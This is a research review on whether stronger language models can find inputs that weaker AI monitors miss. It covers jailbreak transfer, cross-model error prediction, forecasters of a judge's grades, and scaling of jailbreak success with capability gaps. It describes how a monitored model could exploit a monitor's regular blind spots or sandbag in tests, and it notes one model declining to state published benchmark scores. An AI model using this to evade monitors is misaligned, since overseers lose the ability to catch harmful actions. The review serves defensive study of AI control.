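### A shared weakness or a weak target?

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, optimised 100 jailbreaks on each of 19 models and tried them on all 19. They measured the similarity between models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how alike each model's representations of every two prompts are, then compares the results between models on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 26 pairs of models from the same family, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so greater similarity went with slightly less transfer.

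The same-family figure leaves out the model Hermes-2, whose jailbreaks worked on its relatives much better than theirs worked on it. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.78. Differences between families could also explain much of the remaining correlation. In the published transfer rates, every remaining pair in the Mistral family averages at least 29%, while every other same-family pair averages at most 19%. The Mistral pairs also have CKA values of about 1.00. Predicting transfer only from whether a pair belongs to the Mistral family would give a rank correlation of about 0.86.

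Success rates depended far more on the target than on the stand-in. Averaged over the other models, jailbreaks from the best stand-in worked 26% of the time, and those from the worst worked 18% of the time. Average success rates by target ranged from 0% to 73%.

| Target | Success of jailbreaks optimised on the target itself | Success of jailbreaks optimised on other models |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 81% | 60–82% |
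| Mistral | 69% | 19–38% |
| Qwen | 54% | 0–12% |
| Llama-2 | 23% | 0–1% |
| Phi-2 | 0% | 0% |

Jailbreaks optimised on almost any other model worked as well on NeuralChat as those optimised on NeuralChat itself, but no substitute model came close for Qwen or Llama-2. Jailbreaks optimised on Phi-2 worked on NeuralChat 60% of the time, even though they never worked on Phi-2. No failure carried over from Phi-2 in that case, so a high "transfer rate" can simply mean that the target is easy to fool.

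As a defence, Wertheizer and colleagues trained a small add-on that pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model. Other terms in the training keep the defended model's behaviour on harmless prompts stable and steer it towards refusing harmful ones. The defence cut the success rate of transferred jailbreaks on Mistral from 36% to 1.1%. The other four models they defended started at 3% or less by hand-checked counts, so those results provide little evidence of how well the defence works.

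It is also unclear why the method worked on Mistral. When the researchers removed the term that pushes representations apart, transfer still fell to zero, but the model refused 32 percentage points more of the harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 4 points more under the full method. Training towards refusal was therefore enough to stop the jailbreaks, and the term mainly limited these extra refusals. This weakens the case that shared representations cause transfer.

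Defences can also transfer between models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) found that example-based defences designed for a few representative models gave most of the benefit of designing a separate defence for every model.

### From stronger models to weaker ones

For a weaker monitor, the relevant question is whether inputs that fool a stronger model also fool the monitor. Most research tests transfer from weaker models to stronger ones, because outsiders typically have a small open model and want to know about a large commercial one. *JailBound* (2026), for example, used a 14-billion-parameter stand-in and reports average success rates of 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% on a small open Gemma model.

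*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows a rough comparison of the two directions within model families:

| Stand-in | Target | Success on stand-in | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 77% | 81% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | gpt-oss, 120 billion | 84% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 88% | 64% |

The jailbreaks remained just as effective when transferred from a stronger model to a weaker one, but lost some effectiveness when transferred from a weaker model to a stronger one. This is at most a hint that direction matters, because only one pair tested stronger-to-weaker transfer and each row of the table covers a different model family.

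Cai and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks made on larger models also work on smaller ones. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and tried them on six with one billion or fewer. Transfer rates varied a lot with the small model and the method that produced the prompt. But ordinary prompts almost never led a small model to write something unsafe, while jailbreaks often did in at least a few of 20 attempts.

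One defence uses this difference. A small model drafts several responses to a prompt, an existing safety classifier reads them, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% look unsafe. Compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, this reduced misses by an average of 32% while still passing 98% of harmless prompts. The small model is useful here because it is easy to fool, so its unsafe drafts help identify prompts to block. However, some of the small models had little or no safety training, so their unsafe drafts may show only that a request was harmful, not that the jailbreak transferred.

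Whether an attack transfers between models may depend more on their resistance to attack than on their size. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks optimised on a Llama model transferred better to a larger but less resistant Qwen model than the reverse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern in a public red-teaming competition, where attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the less robust ones as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a later competition, warns that participants may inflate such results by reusing a winning strategy on other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples transferred better when they were made on image classifiers trained to resist them. If this holds for language models, a robust monitored model would be a good stand-in for developing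 attacks on a fragile monitor.

### From chat models to monitors

Nearly all of these results concern chat models that decide whether to refuse a request, not monitors. Ball and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that transferred best pushed a model's internal activity away from its "refusal direction", the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless prompts. A jailbreak that works only by suppressing refusal might not change a monitor's score, because a monitor does not have to refuse requests. But a monitor must recognise harm, and if refusal depends on the same internal signal, the jailbreak could lower the monitor's score too.

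The few tests on judges and monitors have had mixed results. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), altered images that caused false alarms in 76% to 86% of attempts on one safety classifier did so in under 4% of attempts on others. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes some inputs that carried over from a small open judge to much larger commercial ones, and others that worked only on the original judge. The image result fits Gupta and colleagues' account, since the classifiers used different image encoders. However, it concerns false alarms, whereas evading a monitor requires it to miss something.

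An agent also has less freedom than a jailbreak researcher, who can add almost any text to a prompt and test many versions on the stand-in. The agent's commands still have to achieve its goal, and a long search for failures could attract attention. So transfer rates from jailbreak studies probably overstate what an agent could achieve during ordinary work, but they may understate the danger from models more capable than the ones tested, many of which are small or several years old.

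The rates are uncertain because other language models usually decide whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that individual judges agreed poorly with human ratings on the distorted text that attacks can produce. In Chang and colleagues' study, the automated judge's labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, but a human check of those labels lowered the estimate to 28%.

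A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by testing its own pair of models. It could collect harmful inputs that fool a plausible stand-in for the monitor, such as the monitored model itself, and check whether the monitor misses them more often than other harmful inputs of the same kind. Without this comparison, a high miss rate may mean only that the monitor is weak, as with NeuralChat. Chang and colleagues' results suggest repeating the test whenever the monitor comes from a new pretraining run, even if its training data has not changed.

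## Can a stronger model predict which inputs a weaker model will get wrong?

A stronger model might forecast a weaker model's mistakes directly, instead of relying on failures that transfer between them. How well this cross-model prediction works depends on what information the stronger model has. If it has seen thousands of the monitor's verdicts, it can learn how that particular monitor tends to judge; otherwise, it must rely on general knowledge of how such models behave. Developers can keep past verdicts away from a monitored model, but they can't easily remove its general knowledge, so weak monitors are less secure if general knowledge is enough to predict their mistakes.

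### Predicting from general knowledge

In 2026 an independent researcher spent a day testing whether newer models could imitate older ones. The researcher asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus to answer multiple-choice maths questions as a named older model would have, then counted how often they chose the same wrong option on questions the older model had got wrong.

GPT-4o chose a wrong option on 105 questions. GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong option on 24 of them when it answered normally, and on 52 when it was prompted to consider what errors GPT-4o was likely to make. Each question had four options, so a model that avoided the right answer and otherwise guessed would have matched GPT-4o on about 35. GPT-5.4 could therefore predict, to some extent, which wrong options were likely to be chosen.

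The stronger models were much worse at predicting which older model would choose a particular wrong answer. To test this, the researcher changed only the name of the older model in the prompt. The two older models had given different answers to every question counted here, so a perfect prediction would have changed with the name each time. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer under both names on 197 of 211 questions (93.4%), and Claude Opus did so on 202 of 209 (96.6%).

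These results suggest that the newer models can imitate a level of ability, though only approximately. The accuracy of GPT-5.4's imitations only partly reflected differences in ability between the named models. The results also suggest that the newer models can't imitate an individual model, even though they had plenty of information about the older ones. GPT-5.4 could recall the older models' release dates and benchmark scores, and few models have had more of their output published and discussed than GPT-4o. But a predictor can learn from a benchmark score only how often a model fails, not which inputs it gets wrong.

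A test on a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, gave a similar result. The prompt about likely errors brought Qwen's answer probabilities closer to the older model's, reducing a standard measure of the distance between them from 0.757 to 0.575. But the two models' preferred answers agreed on 56.2% of questions, up only slightly from 56.0%. The researcher got almost the same reduction in distance, to 0.576, just by making Qwen less confident in all its answers, so the prompt had lowered Qwen's confidence without shifting its mistakes to the questions the older model got wrong.

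Knowing which inputs a typical weak model gets wrong still helps a stronger model predict a particular weak model's errors, because models share many of their mistakes. This knowledge would help a monitored model find weaknesses that its monitor shares with models of similar ability, but not blind spots unique to that monitor.

The experiment was small, and its best-known result, 52 matches, probably overstates performance because it came from the most successful of several prompts tried on that pair of models. A different prompt worked better on a set of short factual questions. Claude Opus did worse with the prompt about likely errors because it usually predicted that the older model would solve the problem and then gave the correct answer. Opus also declined to state other Anthropic models' benchmark scores, even published ones, so its low results may partly reflect a tendency to refuse.

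A more serious limit is that the matches come only from questions the older model, GPT-4o, got wrong. A prompt that led GPT-5.4 to choose tempting wrong answers on every question would have scored just as well, but it couldn't have distinguished the questions GPT-4o got wrong from those it got right. To measure that ability, the researcher would also have had to count how often GPT-5.4 predicted a mistake where GPT-4o made none.

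### When the weaker model reasons first

In those tests, the older models answered without writing out their reasoning. When the researcher let them reason, accuracy on the maths questions rose from 37.6% to 84.8% for Claude Haiku 3 and from 42.4% to 93.6% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.4 scored 74.4% without reasoning, so it could no longer reproduce all of the weaker models' correct answers, let alone their few remaining errors. The prompt about likely mistakes gave at most a modest improvement on those errors.

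Letting a monitor reason before it gives a verdict might therefore make the monitor both more accurate and harder to predict. But GPT-5.4 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to answer without reasoning first. A stronger model that could also reason would probably regain much of its advantage, although a developer might then be able to read its reasoning and notice that it was modelling the monitor. Working step by step also helps more with school maths than with many judgements, so reasoning may help less when a monitor has to decide whether a user's vague instruction covered a deletion.

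### Simulating students

Education researchers study this problem because exam writers want to know how hard a new question is before students try it. A model that could predict students' mistakes would save them an expensive trial. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models about 4,200 questions from medical, English-language and American college admission exams. They showed the models the correct answers and asked how difficult each question would be, then compared the ratings with results from real students.

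The average rank correlation between the models' judgments of question difficulty and how hard the questions were for students was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Models that were better at solving the questions were not reliably better at judging which ones students would find hard.

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as weak students would. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, though GPT-5's fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on the maths questions. The researchers call this the "curse of knowledge". On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students, so a question's difficulty for the models was a poor guide to its difficulty for students.

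These results may understate the risk to an AI monitor for two reasons. First, imitating a mistake is harder than predicting one, and a monitored model only needs to predict it. In the one-day experiment, Claude Opus sometimes identified a likely mistake but then gave the right answer anyway. This counted as a failed imitation, even though part of the prediction may have been correct. Second, the models in the exam study were predicting how students would perform, not how another model would. Their difficulty ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, which suggests that a model may find another model easier to predict than a student.

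The study also reports that models can barely predict their own errors, with an average AUROC of 0.56 across models and 0.67 for GPT-5. However, those figures come from the same difficulty ratings, which the models gave after seeing the answer. Nobody asked the models whether they would get a question wrong themselves, and asking directly might produce better forecasts.

Keeping up a weaker character throughout a conversation is even harder. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil had a profile of its knowledge and misconceptions. The researchers examined 130 conversations in which the model had broken its profile at least once. In all three lessons, the most common violation was showing too much knowledge. In a subtraction lesson, 66.9% of the violations involved knowledge or methods the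 pupil should not have had, and another 12.4% involved the pupil recognising its own misconception or learning when it was not supposed to.

Xu and colleagues then recreated moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had broken its profile. Given only the teacher's last question from the subtraction lesson, the model broke its profile again 61.7% of the time. With the earlier conversation included, it did so between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how they presented it. More capable models generally broke their profiles less often. More reasoning did not consistently help, and in conversations GPT-5.5 broke its profile slightly more often at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning.

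Mistakes are easier to predict when the predictor is given a description of the exact flaw behind them. In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) gave models a specific misconception, such as the belief that the range of a list is its largest number, and asked which wrong answer a student who held it would choose. Models were much worse at this than at solving the problems, but training improved their accuracy by up to 9% and their ability to infer a misconception from a wrong answer by 15%.

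A model generated all the mistakes in the training data. It invented a wrong answer, inferred a misconception that would explain it, and then simulated a student with that misconception. In the strictest version, Ross and Andreas gave more weight to examples where the simulated student arrived back at the invented answer. The tests used misconceptions written by expert teachers, so what the models learned from invented errors carried over to realistic ones. A published account of an AI monitor's typical mistakes could serve the same purpose as the description of a misconception, which would be awkward for developers who want outsiders to check their monitors.

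### Learning from the target's past answers

A predictor that has seen many of the target's answers no longer has to rely on what weak models do in general. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of this kind, and the models it used are now several generations old. It tested whether a model can report facts about itself that an outsider could not learn from its behaviour. It asked models about their own hypothetical answers, such as what the second character of their response to a prompt would be, without letting them write the response first.

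The researchers trained both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on thousands of Llama's answers to such questions, then tested them on new kinds of prompt. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only to 35.2%, levelling off after about 10,000 examples. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

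GPT-4o's low scores are the most relevant to monitoring. Even with thousands of examples, the stronger model could not predict fine details of a weaker model's answers, such as the second character of a text. Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict if a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. GPT-4o predicted this for Llama with 76.5% accuracy, slightly better than Llama's 74.5% for itself and well above the 50% baseline. A monitor's decision to accept an excuse is much coarser than a choice of characters and more like this second behaviour. If the comparison holds, a stronger model could learn a good deal about a weaker monitor from its past decisions.

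### Introspection or similarity?

Binder and colleagues interpret the self-prediction advantage as introspection, meaning that a model has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack. To test this further, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any new training in self-prediction, it then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. They suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked to predict. This would also explain why models failed to predict features of their longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character.

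The same results could have a simpler explanation. A predictor may do better the more closely it resembles its target, and no other model resembles the target as closely as the target itself. If so, a close relative of the target should also predict it well. The study can't show whether this is true, because its outside predictors were developed separately from their targets rather than, say, fine-tuned from the same model.

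Blandfort and Pawar (2026) present the main challenge to the introspective reading in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked for predictions of how often each behaviour would occur in different situations. In one set, they measured how often models gave up a correct answer when the user objected, with exam subjects as the different situations. The scores below are correlations between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and tests.

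| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

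A model's statements about itself matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour rates in other situations, the models' forecasts correlated with their behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted those models' behaviour better from the same records, with a correlation of 0.28.

The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. A model computes a particular answer when it responds to a prompt, and training may teach it to report a feature of that answer. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the model does not compute a rate across many situations in any single response. They also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. Each model got better at the predictions it had practised, but the improvement did not carry over broadly, and the training changed the behaviour the model was meant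 to predict.

The dispute matters less for monitors than for claims about machine self-knowledge, because under either interpretation a monitor is easiest to predict when it is a copy or close relative of the model it monitors. The jailbreak studies support the same conclusion.

The average behaviour of other models (last row of the table) was the best predictor overall, even though it involved no reasoning about the target. It worked best where models had similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations of 0.83 for accuracy in different subjects and 0.89 for cheating on tasks. On one test of whether agents follow company policy, where models differed much more, the correlation was −0.09. How well a similar average would predict a monitor's misses therefore depends on how many misses monitors share, which developers with several monitors could measure. However, these correlations are for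 rates, so even a high one would only help a stronger model predict how often a monitor misses a certain type of input, not which inputs of that type it will miss.

### Forecasters trained on a single model

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict how two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, would behave on individual inputs. Each forecaster was a copy of its target model with an added component that outputs a number. It read one prompt along with the target's reasoning and answer. Some forecasters estimated how likely the target was to give the same answer again, and others estimated how much the answer depended on each part of the prompt. The researchers got the true values by running the target ten times on each version of the prompt.

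They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same material without any training on the target. These are the rank correlations for Qwen:

| What the predictor estimates | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing part of the prompt | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Chance of repeating the answer | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

A copy of a two-billion-parameter model, trained on the right examples, predicted the original model's behavior better than two of the strongest models of the time, using less than a ten-thousandth of their computing power. The gap was largest in predicting how likely the model was to repeat an answer. This is directly relevant to monitors because a predictor has to separate consistent misses from random ones. Frontier models without task-specific training did poorly at the equivalent task.

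The predictors did better on another test, in which they estimated whether a target that had seen a hint would have answered differently without it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.768 with no training on the target, compared with 0.732 for a forecaster trained directly on the task and 0.800 for one first trained on the task about parts of the prompt. As in Binder's test, a capable outside model predicted susceptibility to influence about as well as more specialised predictors.

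The forecasters had two advantages that a monitored model would usually lack. They began as copies of the target, and they could read its reasoning and answer before forecasting. Levy and colleagues used OLMo to test how much each advantage mattered. With everything available, the forecasters scored 0.723 on the effect of removing part of the prompt and 0.568 on the chance of repeating the answer. With only the prompt, they scored 0.567 and 0.348, which was weaker but still well above chance. This prompt-only condition is the closest to predicting a monitor's verdict in advance.

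Starting from random weights rather than the target model's weights lowered the two scores to 0.534 and 0.477. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using the target's weights in particular, because a randomly initialised model also lacks what any trained language model has learned. A fairer test would start from a different trained model of similar size.

The forecasters also did poorly on datasets they had not been trained on. When the researchers trained them on two datasets and tested them on a third, their scores for predicting the chance of a repeated answer fell to between 0.005 and 0.242. Up to about 600 further training steps on the new dataset restored much of the performance in two of the three cases. A model trained to predict a monitor on one kind of task might need many new examples to predict it on another.

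Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested the opposite direction, using internal activity from small open models to predict whether a stronger model would answer a question correctly. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.834 on general-knowledge trivia and 0.643 on a broad set of exam questions. The predictions again transferred poorly between datasets, and the predictor's size mattered less than how well its representations suited the stronger model's pattern of successes.

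A predictor therefore needs examples of its target's successes and failures on similar questions, and a suitable way to represent them, but it doesn't have to be stronger than the target. Developers have far more of a monitor's past verdicts than any monitored model should have, so they could train a small predictor of the monitor's misses and send the inputs it flags to a person.

### Predicting a judge's grade

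The targets in all these studies answered questions or carried out tasks. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to monitoring by having models predict a judge's grades. Before answering a question, eleven models with between 0.9 billion and 120 billion parameters estimated whether Llama 3.3 70B would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". This was meant to let a small model pass a question to a larger one when it expected a poor grade.

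Without help, the small models typically predicted no better than random guessing. Larger models did better, especially those that reasoned first, though results varied widely between datasets. The researchers then gave each model a "report card" that listed its most common grade on each dataset. Some small models improved by up to 55% on average. Fine-tuning on past grades raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy by an average of 52%, compared with 24% for a model with three billion parameters and 7% for one with eight billion.

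Much of this improvement may come from predicting the usual grade for each type of task, rather than from past verdicts making the judge predictable on individual answers. The report card contains nothing about individual questions. A model that usually gets "bad" on competition maths problems can predict many grades correctly by predicting "bad" for all of them, even if it can't tell which of its answers the judge will grade well. Ashley and colleagues note that prediction was much stronger for the smaller models, whose grades were concentrated on fewer values. Predicting this way could identify the types of task on which a monitor is lenient, but not the particular cases the monitor misses.

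The judge also had the correct answers whenever the dataset supplied them, so a model could predict the judge's grade largely by predicting whether its own answer would be right. A monitor has no answer key, and predicting a judge's correct grades is a different skill from predicting its errors. Most of the predictors were also smaller than the judge, whereas the danger in monitoring comes from a predictor more capable than the monitor.

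### Outside observers trained on another model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) mainly aimed to detect misbehaviour by Qwen3.6-27B, such as changing an ethical judgement to please a user or falsely claiming to have run code. The researchers trained Qwen to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. They also trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same questions and answers about Qwen.

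On tests that differed from the training data, the observer that shared Qwen's weights had an average AUROC of 0.907, while the outside observers scored 0.684 and 0.647. The paper treats this as evidence that access to a model's own internal activity gives an advantage that an outside observer can't gain from training data. If so, a stronger model trained on a weaker monitor's behaviour would still predict that behaviour fairly poorly, which would benefit the monitor.

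One of the study's baselines weakens this conclusion. Another external model, which read the same transcripts but was not trained on Qwen's behaviour, scored 0.828. The trained external models may therefore have scored low because their training suited them badly, or because the base models differed, more than because of a limit on what external models can learn. The observers were also judging transcripts of what Qwen had already done. Predicting a monitor's verdict in advance is harder in one respect, because there is no response to read.

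### Copying a weak supervisor's errors

A model can also learn to predict a weaker one as a side effect of training. In weak-to-strong training, a strong student learns from a weak supervisor's labels, some of which are wrong. If the student repeats those errors on new inputs, it has in effect learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this set-up as an early model of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their strong students imitated the weak supervisors to some extent, but imitation seemed harder for larger students. Because students don't copy all of a supervisor's errors, they can be more accurate than the supervisor.

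Burns and colleagues warn that this reassuring pattern may not last. The student models in their experiments had no special training in imitating small models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a system might learn to output whatever its human supervisor would say, including mistakes. A similar argument applies to older AI models. As more of their output appears in training data, a newer model has more chances to learn their habits. But to learn their errors, it would also need some way to tell which outputs were wrong.

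Another of their experiments bears on whether a student that copies mistakes can still recognise them. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from a strong model's internal activity. The classifiers were 72% accurate before the model trained on the task and 78% accurate after it trained on the weak supervisor's flawed labels, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's internal activity. A student might carry information about both the right answer and what the supervisor would say, which a model would have to compare to find a false acceptance. The experiment did not test whether any model makes that comparison.

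Recent theory helps explain which mistakes a student picks up. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a simplified student that can represent only certain patterns and learns as well as possible within that limit. For a single supervisor, their result is

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Here e is the supervisor's error, and P keeps only the part of it that fits patterns the student can represent. A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, because it can't represent all of the truth. The student learns the errors that fit its patterns in full and filters out the rest. Li and Cai give an example with two sets of supervisors that have the same average squared error, 5, and differ only in where most of that error falls. The student's error is 3 when most of it falls outside the student's patterns and 6 when most of it falls within them.

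Applied to monitors, the formula suggests that a student trained on a monitor's verdicts would learn the monitor's regular mistakes, such as accepting any action that mentions a backup, but average out the scattered ones. A model could exploit the regular ones repeatedly, so this training would tend to pass on the more dangerous mistakes.

The formula also implies that a student that can represent more patterns inherits more of the supervisor's error, which seems to contradict the finding that larger students imitate less. But the theory describes a linear learner that fits its labels as closely as it can. The larger students already knew a lot about the tasks before training, and the correct answers may have been easier for them to learn than a smaller model's mistakes. How much a real model copies a monitor will depend on which of these effects is stronger. The balance could change with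 longer training, and it matters most when the monitor's verdicts are used as the reward.

### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments had a stronger model forecast which harmful inputs a weaker monitor would miss. Ashley's study is the closest to forecasting a monitor's verdicts because its target was a judge, but it didn't separate the judge's errors from its correct grades. In the one-day experiment, stronger models predicted the errors of weaker ones, but those errors were wrong answers to maths questions. Levy's study has the closest method because it scored forecasts for individual inputs against repeated runs of the target.

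A direct test would start with a large set of harmful inputs, most of which the stronger model could produce itself. The tester would run the monitor several times on each input to measure how often it misses that input. The stronger model would estimate the probability of a miss for each input before seeing any of the monitor's verdicts. AUROC would measure how well these estimates separate misses from catches overall. The miss rate among the few inputs the stronger model was most confident the monitor would miss is more important, because a model that can choose when to act harmfully needs only those inputs.

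The tester would repeat this with different amounts of information. They might tell the stronger model only that some weaker model is watching, or give it the monitor's name and instructions, or several hundred past verdicts. Comparing the results would show how much protection a developer gains by keeping each piece of information secret. If the forecasts were as good without past verdicts as with them, hiding the verdicts would add little protection.

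Three checks from the existing studies would make the result easier to interpret:

- Swapping the monitor's name for another's, as in the one-day experiment, would show whether the forecasts are about that monitor or about weak models in general.
- Predicting each miss from the average verdict of several other monitors would give a baseline like the one that did best in Blandfort and Pawar's study. If the stronger model can't beat it, its predictions may rest entirely on weaknesses that monitors share, and a developer could respond with a monitor that has fewer of them.
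- Testing on kinds of harm that were absent from the past verdicts would show whether the predictor had learned something general. Levy's and Zhu's results suggest that performance could fall a long way.

The tester would also have to make sure that the stronger model was forecasting as well as it could. Claude Opus was reluctant even to state other models' published scores, and a model working against its developers would have a reason to forecast badly in a test. Training a copy of the model with rewards for accurate forecasts would give a better estimate of its ability than asking it to forecast without that training.

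## Does a wider capability gap make failures easier to find?

The prediction studies compared only a few strong models with a few weak ones, so they can't show whether a stronger model's advantage grows as the capability gap widens. Two studies from 2025 varied the gap across many pairs of models. One measured how often a model could persuade another to break its rules, and the other measured how often models won oversight games against stronger or weaker opponents.

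### Persuasion across 600 pairs of models

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) reports jailbreak tests on more than 600 pairs of models. In each pair, an attacker tried to get a target to comply with 50 harmful requests. The 22 attackers were open models whose safety training the researchers had removed, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The 29 targets included commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, on which guessing scores about 11%.

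More capable attackers succeeded more often, with average success rising almost linearly with exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). Attacks on more capable targets succeeded less often. The best attacker scored 62% on the exam. As targets' scores approached that level, the highest success rate any attacker achieved against them fell slowly, and above it the rate fell quickly.

Exam scores and success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line fits them badly near the ends. The researchers therefore converted both with the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

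logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% counts for much more than the step from 50% to 59%. The capability gap δ is then

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and for each target the researchers fitted the line

logit(success rate) = kδ + b

The slope k is how quickly success rises with the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. Converting the line back to percentages gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

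For example, the target Llama 3.1 8B scores 41% and has a fitted k of 1.45 and b of −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen 2.5 72B, scores 62%. The gap between the logits of their scores is 0.49 − (−0.36), or 0.85. The predicted logit of the success rate is therefore 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43, or 0.81, which is a success rate of 69%. Vicuna 7B, which scores 21%, has a gap of −0.96 with the same target and a predicted success rate of 14%. An attacker as capable as the target would succeed 39% of the time.

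### A strong attacker or a weak target?

A wide gap can mean that the attacker is strong or that the target is weak. A developer deciding how weak a monitor to accept needs to know the effect of the target's weakness. Each curve holds the target fixed and varies only the attacker, so it doesn't show this effect directly, but comparing the curves of different targets gives some indication of it. The table makes this comparison by applying the published fits to a hypothetical attacker that scores 50%.

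| Target | Target's exam score | Predicted success of an attacker scoring 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 85% |

Within a model family, success depended heavily on the attacker's strength and much less on the target's weakness. In the fits, replacing the smallest Llama target with the largest raises the success rate from 63% to 71%. If only the gap mattered, the rate would fall to about 9%, assuming a slope of 1.45 throughout. Among the Qwen models, a very large increase in the target's ability lowers success by only 11 percentage points.

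This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, a jailbreak counts as a success only if the target produces something harmful, and Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which weak models often weren't competent enough to do so. Incompetence doesn't protect a weak monitor in this way, because it can fail just by giving a low score. Second, the target's ability seemed to matter more at the top of the range. Success dropped sharply for the commercial targets, all of which were more capable than every attacker, and the curve fitted to the Qwen family predicted those results well. But commercial models may also have had better safety training, which would produce the same drop.

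### The models that resisted too well

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3) were far harder to persuade than their exam scores would suggest. For example, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B are the same size and score 21% and 22%, but the fitted curves put Qwen 2.5 72B's success rate at about 12% against Llama 2 7B and 93% against Vicuna 7B. The 12% is a rough estimate because the curve fits Llama 2 7B poorly, but a poor fit can't explain a difference this large.

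Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible for these models' extra resistance. Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained on adversarial examples. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even some harmless requests, which in a monitor would show up as false alarms. Still, these models are good evidence that a weak model can resist much stronger ones if its developers train it to do so. Later Llama models lost most of this resistance.

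An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its exam scores in the social sciences, in which the researchers include psychology, philosophy and health, and less strongly with its scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that successful attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness. The evidence for this is thin, because capable models do well in nearly every subject and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasion. If the researchers are right, a monitor is most vulnerable when it reads the monitored model's own explanation of its actions. This would be another reason to remove such explanations, as Anthropic does.

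### Elo ratings for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. The chance that the overseer wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

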